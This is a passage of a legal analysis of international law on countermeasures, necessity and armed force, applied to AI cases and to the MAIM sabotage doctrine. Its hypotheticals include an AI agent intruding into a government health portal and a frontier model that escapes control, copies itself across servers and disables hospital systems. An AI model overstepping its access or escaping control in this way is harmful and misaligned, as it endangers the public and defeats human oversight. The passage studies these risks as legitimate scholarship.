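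Schack (2023), in *Collective Countermeasures Upon Request*, found that states' latest statements leaned clearly towards the legality of at least some collective countermeasures. Colombia's position and New Zealand's revised position have since continued that trend. Delerue, however, finds states' positions too varied and vague to show an agreed rule. His argument is stronger, because Costa Rica is the only government that clearly accepts both kinds, and others that appear to agree are supporting different rules.

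The support is also geographically narrow. Of the 33 states with published positions in June 2025, 22 did not address the question. The 11 that did were New Zealand and ten states in Europe and the Americas. Only 37 states had published any position by October 2026 (Khotcholava 2026, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*). No government has publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure of any kind, so there is almost no state practice in cyberspace to compare with these statements.

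### The freezing of Russian state assets

There is far more state practice outside cyberspace. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the G7 countries, the European Union and others froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia had not invaded them, so the freeze is the largest recent test of whether states think they may take countermeasures in the general interest.

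The freeze on Russian assets largely fits the theory of countermeasures by states that were not injured. Aggression breaches an obligation owed to all states (*erga omnes*), and 141 states condemned the invasion of Ukraine in the General Assembly within a week. A freeze is also reversible. G7 leaders have said that the assets will stay frozen until Russia pays for the damage, and a countermeasure may properly aim to obtain reparation for the victim.

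But most of the governments called the freeze a sanction or a "restrictive measure", not a countermeasure. The G7 promised to respect international law but did not identify the rule that permitted the freeze. When the European Union, the United States and several allies withdrew Russia's normal trading rights in March 2022, they relied on their essential security interests, the language of the WTO's security exception. It is difficult to find *opinio juris* in favour of collective countermeasures in statements that avoid the term.

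A freeze also counts as a countermeasure only if it would otherwise be unlawful, and lawyers disagree about whether it would be. State immunity protects a central bank's property from seizure by foreign courts, but some lawyers think it does not cover a freeze that a government orders without going to court. On that view, the freeze may have been mere retorsion, unless it broke an investment treaty or some other promise to Russia.

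Confiscating Russia's frozen assets would need a stronger justification than freezing them. Oona Hathaway and two co-authors argue that other states could use countermeasures to compel Russia to pay for war damage, because it has breached obligations owed to all states. In December 2025, the European Union made its freeze indefinite, but its leaders decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine without using the Russian assets to back the loan. Belgium, where most of the assets are, feared that it would have to repay Russia if a plan to use them failed in court. This caution fits the rule that countermeasures should be reversible, but financial worries would also explain it.

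Western governments had earlier imposed similar measures on Myanmar, Libya and Syria over serious human rights violations. Dias concluded in 2024 that there was still too little evidence for a right to take countermeasures in the general interest, though support had grown since the invasion. Poland and Ireland, for example, published positions after February 2022 saying that the law had developed over the previous two decades. If more governments explained their sanctions in the same way, the practice could become much better evidence of a rule.

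### Could other states act for Australia?

Nobody has shown that the United States breached an obligation over the Medicare intrusion. That is the first obstacle to countermeasures by Australia and by states acting on its behalf, because their right to act cannot be wider than Australia's.

Suppose again that a federal agency had known about the intrusions in early June and ignored them, in breach of a duty of due diligence. The United States would have owed that duty to Australia because Australian rights were at stake. Japan or Britain would have no legal interest of its own in the Medicare portal, and neither could claim to be acting in the general interest. Austria notes that cyber activities would "rarely breach" an obligation *erga omnes*. An agent looking up medicine spending is very different from Austria's example of an activity that might, which is a state's online campaign inciting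 people to destroy a religious or ethnic group.

The remaining option is for another state to take countermeasures at Australia's request. Australia could ask New Zealand, a close ally that now accepts the principle of such countermeasures. But New Zealand would probably reject the claim that the United States had committed a breach, because it is "not yet convinced" that international law contains a due diligence obligation specific to cyberspace. Its example of when a state might help is also a victim whose own countermeasures would be "neither proportionate nor sufficient", which Australia would struggle to show before it had tried any.

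Australia has not said that such a right exists either. Its 2020 statement refers only to what the "victim-State" may do. If Australia asked other states to take countermeasures against the United States, it would be taking a new legal position that other countries could later cite in disputes with it.

The helping states would also have to coordinate. If Australia and two partners each suspended a benefit worth as much as the whole injury, the United States would lose three times the value of the injury. A tribunal should compare the injury with the combined effect of the measures, because otherwise a victim could avoid the proportionality rule by recruiting more states to help. For this reason, the Commission's 2000 draft would have required the participating states to cooperate.

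Partners that wanted to support Australia could avoid all these problems through joint retorsion. They could protest together, refuse to buy the company's products for government use where their trade agreements allow it, or share what they know about its agents.

### A danger to every country

In the training case, a government might avoid the controversy by arguing that it is itself injured. Under Article 42, a state is injured if the obligation was owed to it individually, or if the breach of a shared obligation specially affects it. The best ground is again the host state's failure to notify, since it arguably owed any such duty to each country at risk individually.

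The host state would reply that a danger to the whole world specially affects no state. This is a good answer to a claim based on the general duty to prevent harm, but it is less convincing against a claim based on the duty to notify, because notice goes to particular governments and each can complain that it did not receive it. No court has considered either argument in a case about a global technological risk.

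If no state is injured, other governments have to show that the host state owed its duty to all states. The ICJ said in 2025 that duties to protect the environment are owed to all states, but a court would have to extend that reasoning to AI. If it did, any state could demand under Article 48 that the host state end a continuing breach, for example by carrying out the missing assessment. This would help other governments even without countermeasures, because the host state could no longer dismiss their complaints as interference in its industrial policy.

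Countermeasures would still be hard to justify. Costa Rica, Austria and Colombia accept them for breaches of obligations *erga omnes* in general. Poland and Ireland emphasize peremptory norms, such as the ban on aggression, and failing to assess a training run is not comparable to aggression. In 2005, the Institut de Droit International, a private body of leading scholars, supported countermeasures by all states only after a grave, widely acknowledged breach. In the training case, governments would still be arguing about whether a breach had occurred.

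Governments could settle much of this by treaty. Article 42 also treats every party as injured when a breach radically changes the position of all the others. The Commission had in mind agreements such as disarmament treaties, under which each party holds back only because the others do. A treaty limiting frontier training would probably work the same way, so if one party secretly exceeded the limit, all the others could respond as injured states, unless the treaty set a different procedure.

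### The fear of abuse

The main policy objection to collective countermeasures is that strong states would use them against weak ones. The International Law Commission had the same worry about all countermeasures, and Crawford wrote that people associate collective ones with "a history of power politics and gunboat diplomacy". In 2021, Brazil recalled that several states had criticised countermeasures for the same reason, and added that hackers can disguise their origin, so a victim may retaliate against the wrong country.

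In the clearest recent example of states openly relying on countermeasures, Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates imposed a land, sea and air blockade on Qatar in 2017, accusing it of supporting terrorism. They later defended these measures before the ICJ as countermeasures. Some of the four claimed to be directly injured, and Delerue notes that the others' measures can be seen as a response to the breach of an obligation owed to a group of states. In 2020, the Court ruled only that the UN's civil aviation body could hear Qatar's complaint about the closed airspace, so it never decided whether that defence was valid.

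AI would give governments a strong motive to abuse such countermeasures. A country whose companies lead the field could accuse a rival of reckless training, claim that the danger concerns every state, and use countermeasures to hold the rival back. China already objects to this kind of supervision. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that all countries may choose their own path in developing AI and that none should "unilaterally impose rules on others".

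One reply is that the present law already favours the strong. The United States can take effective countermeasures when it is injured, but the island state cannot, and a ban on outside help preserves that imbalance. New Zealand and Ireland both mention the gap in capability between states. The imbalance is a good argument for action on request, because the weaker state decides whether to ask for help. It is a weaker argument for action in the general interest, which a powerful state could take without consulting anyone.

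Estonia's comparison with self-defence also suggests that if allies may help only after an armed attack, a victim of repeated lesser operations has a reason to call them an armed attack. Peaceful collective countermeasures would give it a less dangerous option. However, each additional state that joins a dispute can make a mistake or provoke retaliation, and a cyber countermeasure is easy to mistake for a new attack.

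Supporters also point out the ordinary limits on countermeasures would still apply. These limits work best if someone other than the accuser can check the accusation. When the accusation is aggression, a large majority in the General Assembly is at least a rough check, and satellite pictures of tanks crossing a border are hard to dispute.

A reckless training run is much harder to verify from outside. The evidence would be test results inside a company, which other governments might learn of only through a spy or a whistleblower, and experts could disagree about what the results mean. A public request from the victim would provide some protection against a pretext in the island state's case, but a training run may have no victim to make one, so an independent finding that the project is dangerous would be a better safeguard. No global body has the power to enter a laboratory and make such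 a finding, so a government that acted would be relying on its own intelligence about a possible commercial or military rival.

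## Necessity as an excuse for acting without a prior breach

In the training case, other governments would struggle to prove that the host state has already broken the law, and without that proof they cannot take countermeasures. A plea of necessity does not require proof of wrongdoing. A state that pleads necessity accepts that it is departing from an obligation, but argues that it had no other way to protect something essential from a grave danger. The danger can come from a storm, a financial crisis or a computer program, and the state whose rights suffer may have done nothing wrong.

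In *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, Lahmann (2023) gives the example of Norwegian engineers who find that malware is causing violent pressure swings in a gas pipeline, which will probably burst within hours. They trace the malware to a server near Moscow but cannot tell who owns it. Norway has no time to prove that Russia is responsible, so it cannot safely justify destroying the server as a countermeasure. It might, however, be able to plead necessity. The plea looks even better suited to an AI system that nobody controls, because there may be no human attacker to identify.

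But states have rarely succeeded with it. The International Law Commission expected necessity to be available "only rarely", and it drafted Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility as a prohibition with exceptions. A state may not plead necessity unless it meets all of these conditions:

1. It is protecting an essential interest, which may be its own, its people's or that of the international community as a whole.
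2. A grave and imminent peril threatens that interest.
3. Breaching the obligation is the only way to protect the interest. A lawful alternative rules out the plea even if it is more expensive or less convenient.
4. The breach does not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community.
5. The obligation does not itself exclude the plea. Some treaties on armed conflict do, because their authors wrote them for emergencies.
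6. The state has not contributed substantially to the peril.

In the training case, governments can meet the first condition more easily than they can meet the requirements for countermeasures. They can act to protect their own people, so they do not have to show that the host state owed them a duty.

### The wreck of the Torrey Canyon

In 1998, while the Commission was still drafting, Britain warned that the plea of necessity was open to "very serious abuse". Yet Britain's conduct three decades earlier is one of the best-known examples of necessity.

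On 18 March 1967, the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon*, carrying about 120,000 tons of crude oil, ran onto rocks off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. Ships sprayed the slick with detergent, and a Dutch salvage company tried to pull the tanker free. Oil reached the Cornish beaches anyway, and after eight days the ship began to break up. British aircraft then bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil.

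A state normally has no right to destroy a foreign ship on the high seas. When Britain bombed one, it offered no legal justification, but emphasised the extreme danger and said it had decided to bomb only after everything else had failed. Neither the owner nor any government protested.

The facts fit Article 25 well. The oil was already coming ashore, Britain had tried gentler methods, and burning the wrecked ship did Liberia little harm. But the incident is weaker as a legal precedent, because Britain never invoked necessity, and other governments may have stayed silent only because nobody wanted the wreck.

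In 1969, governments concluded a convention on oil pollution emergencies at sea so that states would not have to rely on the plea of necessity in the next such accident. Schaller (2017) explains in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* that a state intervening under the convention must consult and notify those affected, keep its measures proportionate and follow rules on compensation.

### Hungary abandons a dam

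The leading judgment on necessity is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*. In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. A power station at Gabčíkovo, in Czechoslovakia, would release water in bursts when demand for electricity peaked, and a dam at Nagymaros, in Hungary, would even out the changes in water level downstream. Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it in October.

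Hungary accepted that the treaty was in force but pleaded a "state of ecological necessity". It predicted that plants and animals along the old riverbed would die out, and that the wells supplying two-thirds of Budapest's water would yield less and dirtier water.

In 1997 the International Court of Justice readily accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but found that Hungary had not established the required peril. Hungary had repeatedly asked for new studies because it was uncertain what the dams would do, and the Court held that uncertainty alone, however serious, cannot establish a peril. Imminence, it said, "goes far beyond the concept of 'possibility'". But the Court said a distant peril can be imminent if the evidence at the time the state acts shows that the peril is no less "certain and inevitable" for being far off.

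Both sides had submitted large amounts of scientific evidence, but the Court did not decide whose science was better. At Nagymaros, much of the danger depended on how intensively the power station would run, which the two governments had not yet settled. The threat to Budapest's wells was more pressing, but dredging for building materials had already lowered the riverbed there before 1980. At Gabčíkovo, Hungary's own Academy of Sciences had said that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after construction.

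Hungary also had alternatives. It could have dumped gravel into the river to rebuild the bed, or purified river water for Budapest. These counted as alternatives even though they would have cost more. Negotiations were also under way and might have changed the project without ending it.

Finally, the Court held that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if the peril had been real, because it had helped cause the situation. Hungary had signed the treaty after many technical studies, asked in 1983 for the work to slow down, asked in 1989 for it to speed up, and then stopped it three months later.

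In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project*, the Hungarian judge Herczegh (1997), one of the dissenters, complained that the majority gave ecological concerns "a very modest place". He accepted that judges cannot settle questions of biology or hydrology, but thought they could and should have ruled on the legal consequences of facts that one side alleged and the other admitted or did not address.

### How tribunals read "only way"

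Most pleas of necessity fail because the state had another option. In 2004, for example, the ICJ was not convinced that Israel could protect itself only by building a wall along the route it had chosen through occupied Palestinian territory.

Arbitrators disagreed about this condition after Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001. Argentina had promised foreign investors in its gas industry to calculate their tariffs in dollars, then broke that promise with emergency laws. Several American companies sued over much the same measures. In *LG&E*, the tribunal accepted Argentina's defence for about 17 months of the crisis, reasoning that the government needed an across-the-board response even if there were several ways to design one. But it relied mainly on an emergency clause in the investment treaty and used necessity only as support. In *Sempra*, another tribunal rejected the plea of necessity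 in 2007 because "there are always many approaches" to an economic crisis.

Lahmann reports that the scholars Federica Paddeu and Michael Waibel criticize the strict approach. They argue that a government in a complex crisis has to take many measures at once, so a court that examines each one separately will never find that any of them was the only way. Judges also know how the crisis ended and can easily imagine a better option that the government could not see at the time.

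Lahmann thinks the first criticism matters less for cyber incidents, which usually have a single source. One runaway model would also be a single source. But if ten laboratories are racing to build similar systems, the danger looks more like Argentina's crisis, because stopping one laboratory would leave the other nine running.

### State positions on cyber emergencies

At least eight governments have accepted that necessity can excuse a cyber operation. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* quotes the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Japan, Sweden and Switzerland mostly restate Article 25, but the other five say more about how they would apply it.

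The Netherlands regards electricity, water supply and banking as essential interests. Germany adds that every state has an essential interest in protecting its citizens from serious physical harm, whichever system is attacked. Neither government requires physical damage. The Netherlands gives severe shocks to financial markets and the loss of virtually the entire internet as examples of a sufficiently serious danger, and says that mere inconvenience is not enough. Germany would accept a less serious danger if the interest is more important to the basic functioning of the state.

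Germany and the Czech Republic would let a state act before it has worked out the total damage. Germany would also let it act before it knows who is behind an operation, as long as it keeps trying to find out. The Czech Republic would still require evidence that clearly establishes the peril, and the Netherlands would require that others can objectively verify the threat. France adds that its measures would remain peaceful.

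Norway goes furthest in allowing states to infringe the rights of innocent countries. If someone uses infrastructure in a third country for an unlawful cyber operation, Norway says the victim state may, under certain conditions, disrupt that operation, even though this violates the third country's sovereignty and the law on countermeasures does not permit it.

These positions help a state facing an attack, which is the situation the eight governments had in mind. None of them discusses a dangerous technology that is still in a laboratory. In 2017, Schaller knew of no case in which a state had pleaded necessity over a cyber incident.

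The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* also accepts the plea, but interprets imminence more loosely. It treats a peril as imminent whenever the last "window of opportunity" to prevent it is about to close, even if the harm itself is some way off. The state must also act as a reasonable state would in the same circumstances.

Schaller doubts that this test reflects customary law. He worries that it makes early action easy to defend, and that governments will use it as a pretext for breaking into foreign networks. He also points out that a state acting long before the harm will find it harder to prove both that the harm was likely and that nothing else could have prevented it.

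### How certain a catastrophe must be

The training case easily involves an essential interest, and mass deaths or a long failure of the power grid would be grave. Imminence is much harder to show, because before anyone abroad is hurt, the company must finish the model and lose control of it, and the model must then escape and do serious damage. If each step were 80 per cent likely once the previous one had happened, the chance of disaster would be about 41 per cent.

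That is not "certain and inevitable", even though most people would call it an emergency. The duty to prevent cross-border harm covers even a low probability of disaster, but Article 25 does not let greater severity make up for lower probability. A state may therefore have a duty to guard against a danger in its own territory even if that danger is not certain enough to excuse another state's breach.

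The acting government's best answer is that the Court's strict phrase concerned distant perils. If the company will finish training next week, the danger is close. The International Law Commission also accepted "a measure of uncertainty" about the future, as long as the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. It recognised that informed experts may disagree about whether a peril exists and how grave it is, so disagreement among AI researchers does not automatically defeat the plea.

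Whether a harm counts as imminent may also depend on the kind of uncertainty involved. Schaller discusses the legal scholar Caroline Foster's argument that courts should interpret imminence more generously when the science is uncertain than when the harm depends on what a person decides to do. A model that might escape on its own resembles the first situation, while one that a terrorist might misuse resembles the second. Schaller thinks that interpreting imminence with similar generosity for suspicious computer code could seriously increase the risk of escalation. His concern also applies to AI, since a rival's intentions and its model's abilities are both hard to judge from outside.

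The quality of the evidence would probably decide the case. Hungary lost partly because its own scientists said they could not yet tell what would happen. In the training case, the company's own tests predict a loss of control. On Herczegh's approach, if the host state did not dispute those results, a court could attach legal consequences to them without settling the wider debate about AI risk. But the acting state would also need evidence about the later steps, from the model's escape to the damage abroad.

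Some lawyers would rely on precaution where evidence is missing. Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle gives a state a legal justification if others challenge its restrictions on AI development. This argument may help a government defend rules on its own companies or imports. It fits poorly with an operation inside another country, because necessity requires the state to prove the peril, while precaution applies where proof is missing. The Court did not apply the principle in Hungary's favour in 1997, and *Buds to Blossom Later* (Nagy, 2022) tries to explain why.

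A court that followed the 1997 judgment would probably reject the plea if the only evidence was that the company expected to lose control of its model. The plea would become arguable if the run was about to finish and the tests also showed how the model could cause mass harm.

### Talks, export controls and other ways to stop the run

The acting state must also show that it had no lawful alternative, so a simple precaution that it could have taken can defeat the plea. In the incident case, if Australian officials had caught OpenAI's agent inside the Medicare portal, they could have disconnected the portal, so they could not have justified hacking OpenAI's servers as necessary.

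In the training case, the alternatives include all forms of retorsion. The International Law Commission also counted cooperation with other states and action through international organisations as alternatives. A government would therefore have to explain why it did not bring the matter to the United Nations or ask the state hosting the company's rented computers to cut them off.

Export controls defeat a plea of necessity only if they would work in time, and they would not if the host state already has enough chips to finish the training run.

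Similarly, talks weaken the acting state's plea of necessity if they have a realistic chance of succeeding before the danger materialises, as the Court thought Hungary's might. They weaken it much less if the host state is using them to stall. The acting state could test this by offering to keep talking if the company pauses the training. If the host state refuses even a short pause, the acting state can more easily argue that negotiation would not have prevented the harm.

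Lahmann suggests that governments prepare emergency plans whose steps range from purely defensive to intrusive. He would give a state that followed such a plan the benefit of the doubt, even if experts later found that a milder step would have been enough. He would normally also require the state to notify the country where the danger originates, unless that would be futile or counterproductive. For AI, the defensive steps might include isolating hospital networks and power stations from the internet, though a government could hardly keep them isolated indefinitely.

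The operation must also protect the interest used to justify it. If the company can restart from a saved copy the next morning, a remote interruption achieves almost nothing. A delay of a few weeks might be enough if the government has a plan for using the time, for example to complete an inspection the host state has already agreed to.

### The host state's interests

A short interruption of a commercial training run would cost the company money but would probably not seriously impair an essential interest of the host state. The result could be different if the same data centre also served hospitals. It could also be different if the host state's defence laboratory ran the project, because the state would then argue that the model was essential to its security.

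The acting state could argue that the host state's own people are also in danger. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes the plea of necessity as an excuse for breaching an obligation to "a less imperilled State". If an uncontrolled system could kill people everywhere, the host state is just as imperilled, and stopping the training run protects it too. This argument depends on proof of the danger, because without it the acting state is substituting its own judgment for the host state's on whether the host state is safe.

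Schaller finds little state practice behind the requirement to balance the two states' interests, and thinks the resulting uncertainty makes it easier for a government to ignore the damage it does to others. But the Court listed the requirement among the conditions that reflect customary law, so a government would be unwise to assume it can skip the balancing.

### Whether a state in the AI race can plead necessity

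A government that has pushed its own companies to train faster may have contributed to the peril. The contribution must be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". Having a competitive AI industry is probably not enough by itself, since the host state's company chose on its own to continue after its tests.

The case against the acting state is stronger if it helped this particular project, for example by selling the company its chips, funding the research or letting its own scientists work on the model after the warning signs appeared. Hungary lost because of its conduct over the same dams it later called dangerous. A government that pressed the host state to speed up a joint AI project, and then condemned the project as reckless, would be in much the same position.

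It is less clear whether general participation in an AI race counts as contributing to the danger. The host state could argue that its company cut corners only because a rival country was doing the same. Paddeu and Waibel would require some fault, such as negligence, and a causal link, but Lahmann reports that investment tribunals are divided on this. Under a fault test, a government that had offered to accept mutual limits would be in a better position than one that had blocked them. A small country with no frontier laboratory would have contributed least, though it may lack the technical ability to carry out the operation.

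Weak cyber defences could also count against a state that pleads necessity. The Tallinn experts thought that a state can still plead necessity if it has merely failed to protect its networks. Lahmann disagrees, because governments have repeatedly accepted that they should protect their critical infrastructure. He would treat neglect as one factor in deciding whether a state contributed to the emergency, but only if the state was at fault, so that poorer states are not penalised for lacking resources.

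### Stopping and paying

Necessity excuses a breach only while the danger lasts, so the acting state must stop interfering with the company's computers once the host state has ordered proper containment and an independent check confirms that it works. If the danger only lessens, the acting state must resume complying with its obligations as far as the remaining danger allows. It could not stay inside the network just because the next model might also be dangerous.

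Under Article 27, a state that acts out of necessity may still have to pay for the losses it causes. The International Law Commission was concerned that the state might otherwise shift the cost of protecting itself onto an innocent one. The Commission gave no rule on when a state must pay, and left the states involved to agree on it. In 1997, Hungary conceded that it would owe compensation even if its plea of necessity succeeded.

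The host state in the training case is not entirely innocent, because it knew of the danger and did nothing. The acting state could argue that it should pay less compensation, or none, but Article 27 does not settle this. A government sincerely worried about a catastrophe should be willing to pay for a few weeks of lost computing, and an early offer to do so would help show that it was not trying to hurt a competitor.

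### A system that has already escaped

Suppose instead that the model has escaped, is copying itself between servers in several countries, and has begun to shut down hospital systems. The peril is already present, and governments do not need to know whether the company, the host state or a thief released the model to invoke necessity. Norway's position suggests that they may also be able to act on servers in countries that have done nothing wrong.

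A state would still have to try patches, disconnection and requests for help first, if there was time. Many of the countries involved would probably agree to removing the copies, and a state acting with a country's consent does not need an excuse. Necessity would matter most where a government could not be reached within hours or refused to help.

The acting state would also have to show that its operation could work. Deleting one copy of the AI does little good if thousands remain, but a program that finds and deletes every copy might damage many uninvolved systems. If the program threatened to shut down another country's power grid, the acting state would fail the condition on other states' essential interests.

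The state where the model was developed may know most about how to stop it, but may also have contributed to the emergency. If its defence laboratory built the model, the state's contribution would be hard to deny. If a private company built it, other states could argue that the government contributed by failing to regulate the company, since the Court held that Hungary had contributed "by act or omission". A state that had not contributed could act instead, using technical information from the developer.

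Governments could agree on procedures before such an emergency. Schaller proposes using the 1969 oil pollution convention as a starting point for rules on serious cyber incidents. Jon Truby has called for a global legal and diplomatic plan in case a superintelligent system escapes human control, according to *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, from the Centre for International Law at NUS. An agreement might give each government a contact who can approve an emergency shutdown at any hour, and settle who pays for the damage.

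### Why necessity cannot excuse aggression

In August 1914, Germany invaded neutral Belgium on its way to attack France. Its chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, told parliament that "necessity knows no law". The International Law Commission described the occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg as perhaps the classic abuse of the plea of necessity.

Under Article 26, necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombing another state's territory. A government therefore could not use necessity to excuse a missile strike on the data centre in the training case, even if it proved that the danger was certain and that nothing else would stop it. The *Torrey Canyon* bombing is not a precedent for such a strike, because Britain destroyed a wreck on the high seas and did not attack Liberia.

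Opinions differ on whether necessity can excuse smaller uses of force that might not amount to aggression. Belgium pleaded necessity for its military intervention in the Congo in 1960, but the Security Council did not discuss the intervention on that basis. The Tallinn experts left the question open. Schaller argues that the whole ban on force is peremptory, so that any exception, such as self-defence or a Security Council decision, must come from the rules on force themselves. The Commission likewise did not intend Article 25 to cover conduct that those rules already regulate. This dispute would matter if a remote operation destroyed the company's machines.

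## Armed force against AI projects

Because necessity cannot excuse aggression, a government that wants to bomb a data centre must justify the strike under the law on the use of force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, and customary international law contains the same ban. A state may still use force on another's territory if that state consents, if the Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence. The host state in the training case will not consent, so without Council authorisation, the acting state has to rely on self-defence.

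Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The defending state must immediately report its actions to the Security Council. Under customary law, its response must also be proportionate and necessary to deal with the attack.

### Force that falls short of an armed attack

In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ held that only "the most grave forms of the use of force" are armed attacks. A minor border clash does not qualify, and neither does giving rebels weapons, although that may be an unlawful use of force. A state that suffers lesser force can protest or take peaceful countermeasures, but it may not strike back. This rule makes small clashes less likely to grow into wars, but it leaves the victim of repeated small attacks with few good options.

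The United States does not accept the gap between a use of force and an armed attack. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force. If a foreign agency hacked the cooling system of an American data centre and ruined a few hundred chips, this would probably be a use of force but not an armed attack under the ICJ's approach, so the United States could not reply with missiles. On the American view, it could if the reply was necessary and proportionate.

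### When a cyber operation counts as force

The Charter's ban on force is not limited to particular weapons, so most governments judge whether a cyber operation counts as force by its effects. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) gives the clear example of software that crashes planes by attacking air traffic control.

Governments disagree about whether non-physical harm counts as force. Buchan finds that a growing number, including New Zealand and Costa Rica, would count it if it is comparable to the harm from a conventional attack. He agrees, and thinks disabling networks or deleting data can qualify if the effects are serious enough. Norway would go further and include sabotaging a banking system if this causes widespread economic damage. Buchan considers this too broad because he thinks the ban on force is about violence.

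An operation that burned out thousands of chips would probably count as force because it would destroy property on a large scale, while one that only paused a training run probably would not. Deleting the model is harder to classify because it would damage no hardware but could destroy months of very expensive work. A government that treats serious data loss as force might classify the deletion as force too.

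The experts behind the *Tallinn Manual* agreed that Stuxnet, which wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, was a use of force, but disagreed about whether it was also an armed attack. Governments never had to take a position on either question. No state admitted responsibility, so none had to defend the operation in public, and Iran did not claim a right to use force in reply. Corn and Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, treat this kind of sabotage as an old tool of statecraft. They cite German agents' destruction of two million tons of war supplies in New York harbour in 1916, before the United States entered the First World War. But a state that sabotages in secret makes no claim about the law, so its conduct is poor evidence that the law allows sabotage.

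### A strategy of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that if one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

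*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could invent weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals could not trust a promise never to do so, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system. They could act against the project because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, and security at most laboratories is lax. Under MAIM, the rivals disable the project before it can threaten them, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation.

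Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tests the prediction on the case of an American project and a Chinese response. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that China would then sabotage the project effectively, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. He also observes that states routinely carry out cyberattacks, whereas missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside what governments accept.

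Even if the prediction about what governments may do is right, it does not establish that their actions would be lawful. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the American research institute RAND objected that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI development is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is coercive, while a rival that threatens sabotage is only trying to preserve a balance of power. They say the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war".

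That is a political argument, and it does not meet the more specific test in Article 51. The Charter does not give states a right to preserve the balance of power, and "act of war" is not one of its legal tests. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that governments do not yet widely see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect norms to adapt. However, the ban on aggression is peremptory, so only a new rule with the same status could change it, and the support of a few powerful states would not be enough to create one.

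Deterrence also depends on threats, and Article 2(4) bans threats as well as force. The ICJ held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat is unlawful if the threatened force would be. A government that announced it would bomb any laboratory that fully automated its AI research could therefore breach Article 2(4) by the announcement alone, unless self-defence would justify the bombing. Threatening a cyber operation below the level of force would not breach Article 2(4), though it might breach the ban on intervention.

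Some campaigners for a halt to superintelligence expressly rely on self-defence. *Article XII*, a clause in If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". It would let a party destroy AI hardware as a last resort, even in a state that had not joined the treaty. Parties might be able to consent in advance to such attacks on themselves, but they cannot consent for other states, so the clause can justify an attack on a non-party only if the general law of self-defence already does.

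### What a rival can see from outside

A state that claims self-defence has to prove the facts that justify it. The United States destroyed Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf after a missile and a mine hit ships. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the ICJ rejected the United States' self-defence argument, partly because the United States could not prove that Iran was responsible. Federica D'Alessandra of the International Bar Association (IBA) says in the IBA's *Airstrikes on Iran* that a state using force against a threat must likewise show that the threat was imminent.

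Finding a large AI project is fairly easy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as about 10,000 high-end AI chips. Learning what the chips are doing is much harder, because the same data centre could be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Delaney adds that even a government with good spies inside a laboratory may fail to predict what an unprecedented technology will do.

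David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, argues that once AI systems do all the research on their successors, they might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, according to most projections, this would take months to years. They accept that poor visibility could cause a premature attack, but attribute this danger to the race to build superintelligence rather than to MAIM in particular.

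Governments have used force on disputed evidence before. In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the United States destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles. It invoked Article 51 and said the factory was linked to chemical weapons, relying largely on a soil sample. Sudan said the factory made medicines and asked for a UN investigation, which never took place. A government that bombed a data centre because of leaked test results could end up in a similar dispute, having destroyed the best evidence in the attack.

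### Building a capability is not an attack

On the narrowest reading, Article 51 allows self-defence only once an attack has begun. A training run does not meet this test, even if its purpose is hostile, because it does not yet involve force against anyone. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ said that the only limits on a state's level of armaments are those the state has accepted, for example by treaty. This is especially unhelpful to supporters of MAIM. If a state may build up its army without this counting as an attack on its neighbours, it is hard to see why building a powerful AI system should be an attack in itself.

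In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice did not say that a threat to a state's survival creates a right of self-defence without an armed attack. Supporters of using force could still cite the opinion, because the Court could not decide whether a state may ever use nuclear weapons in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when its very survival is at stake. But the Court was considering which weapons a state may use once it has a right of self-defence.

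### How close an attack must be

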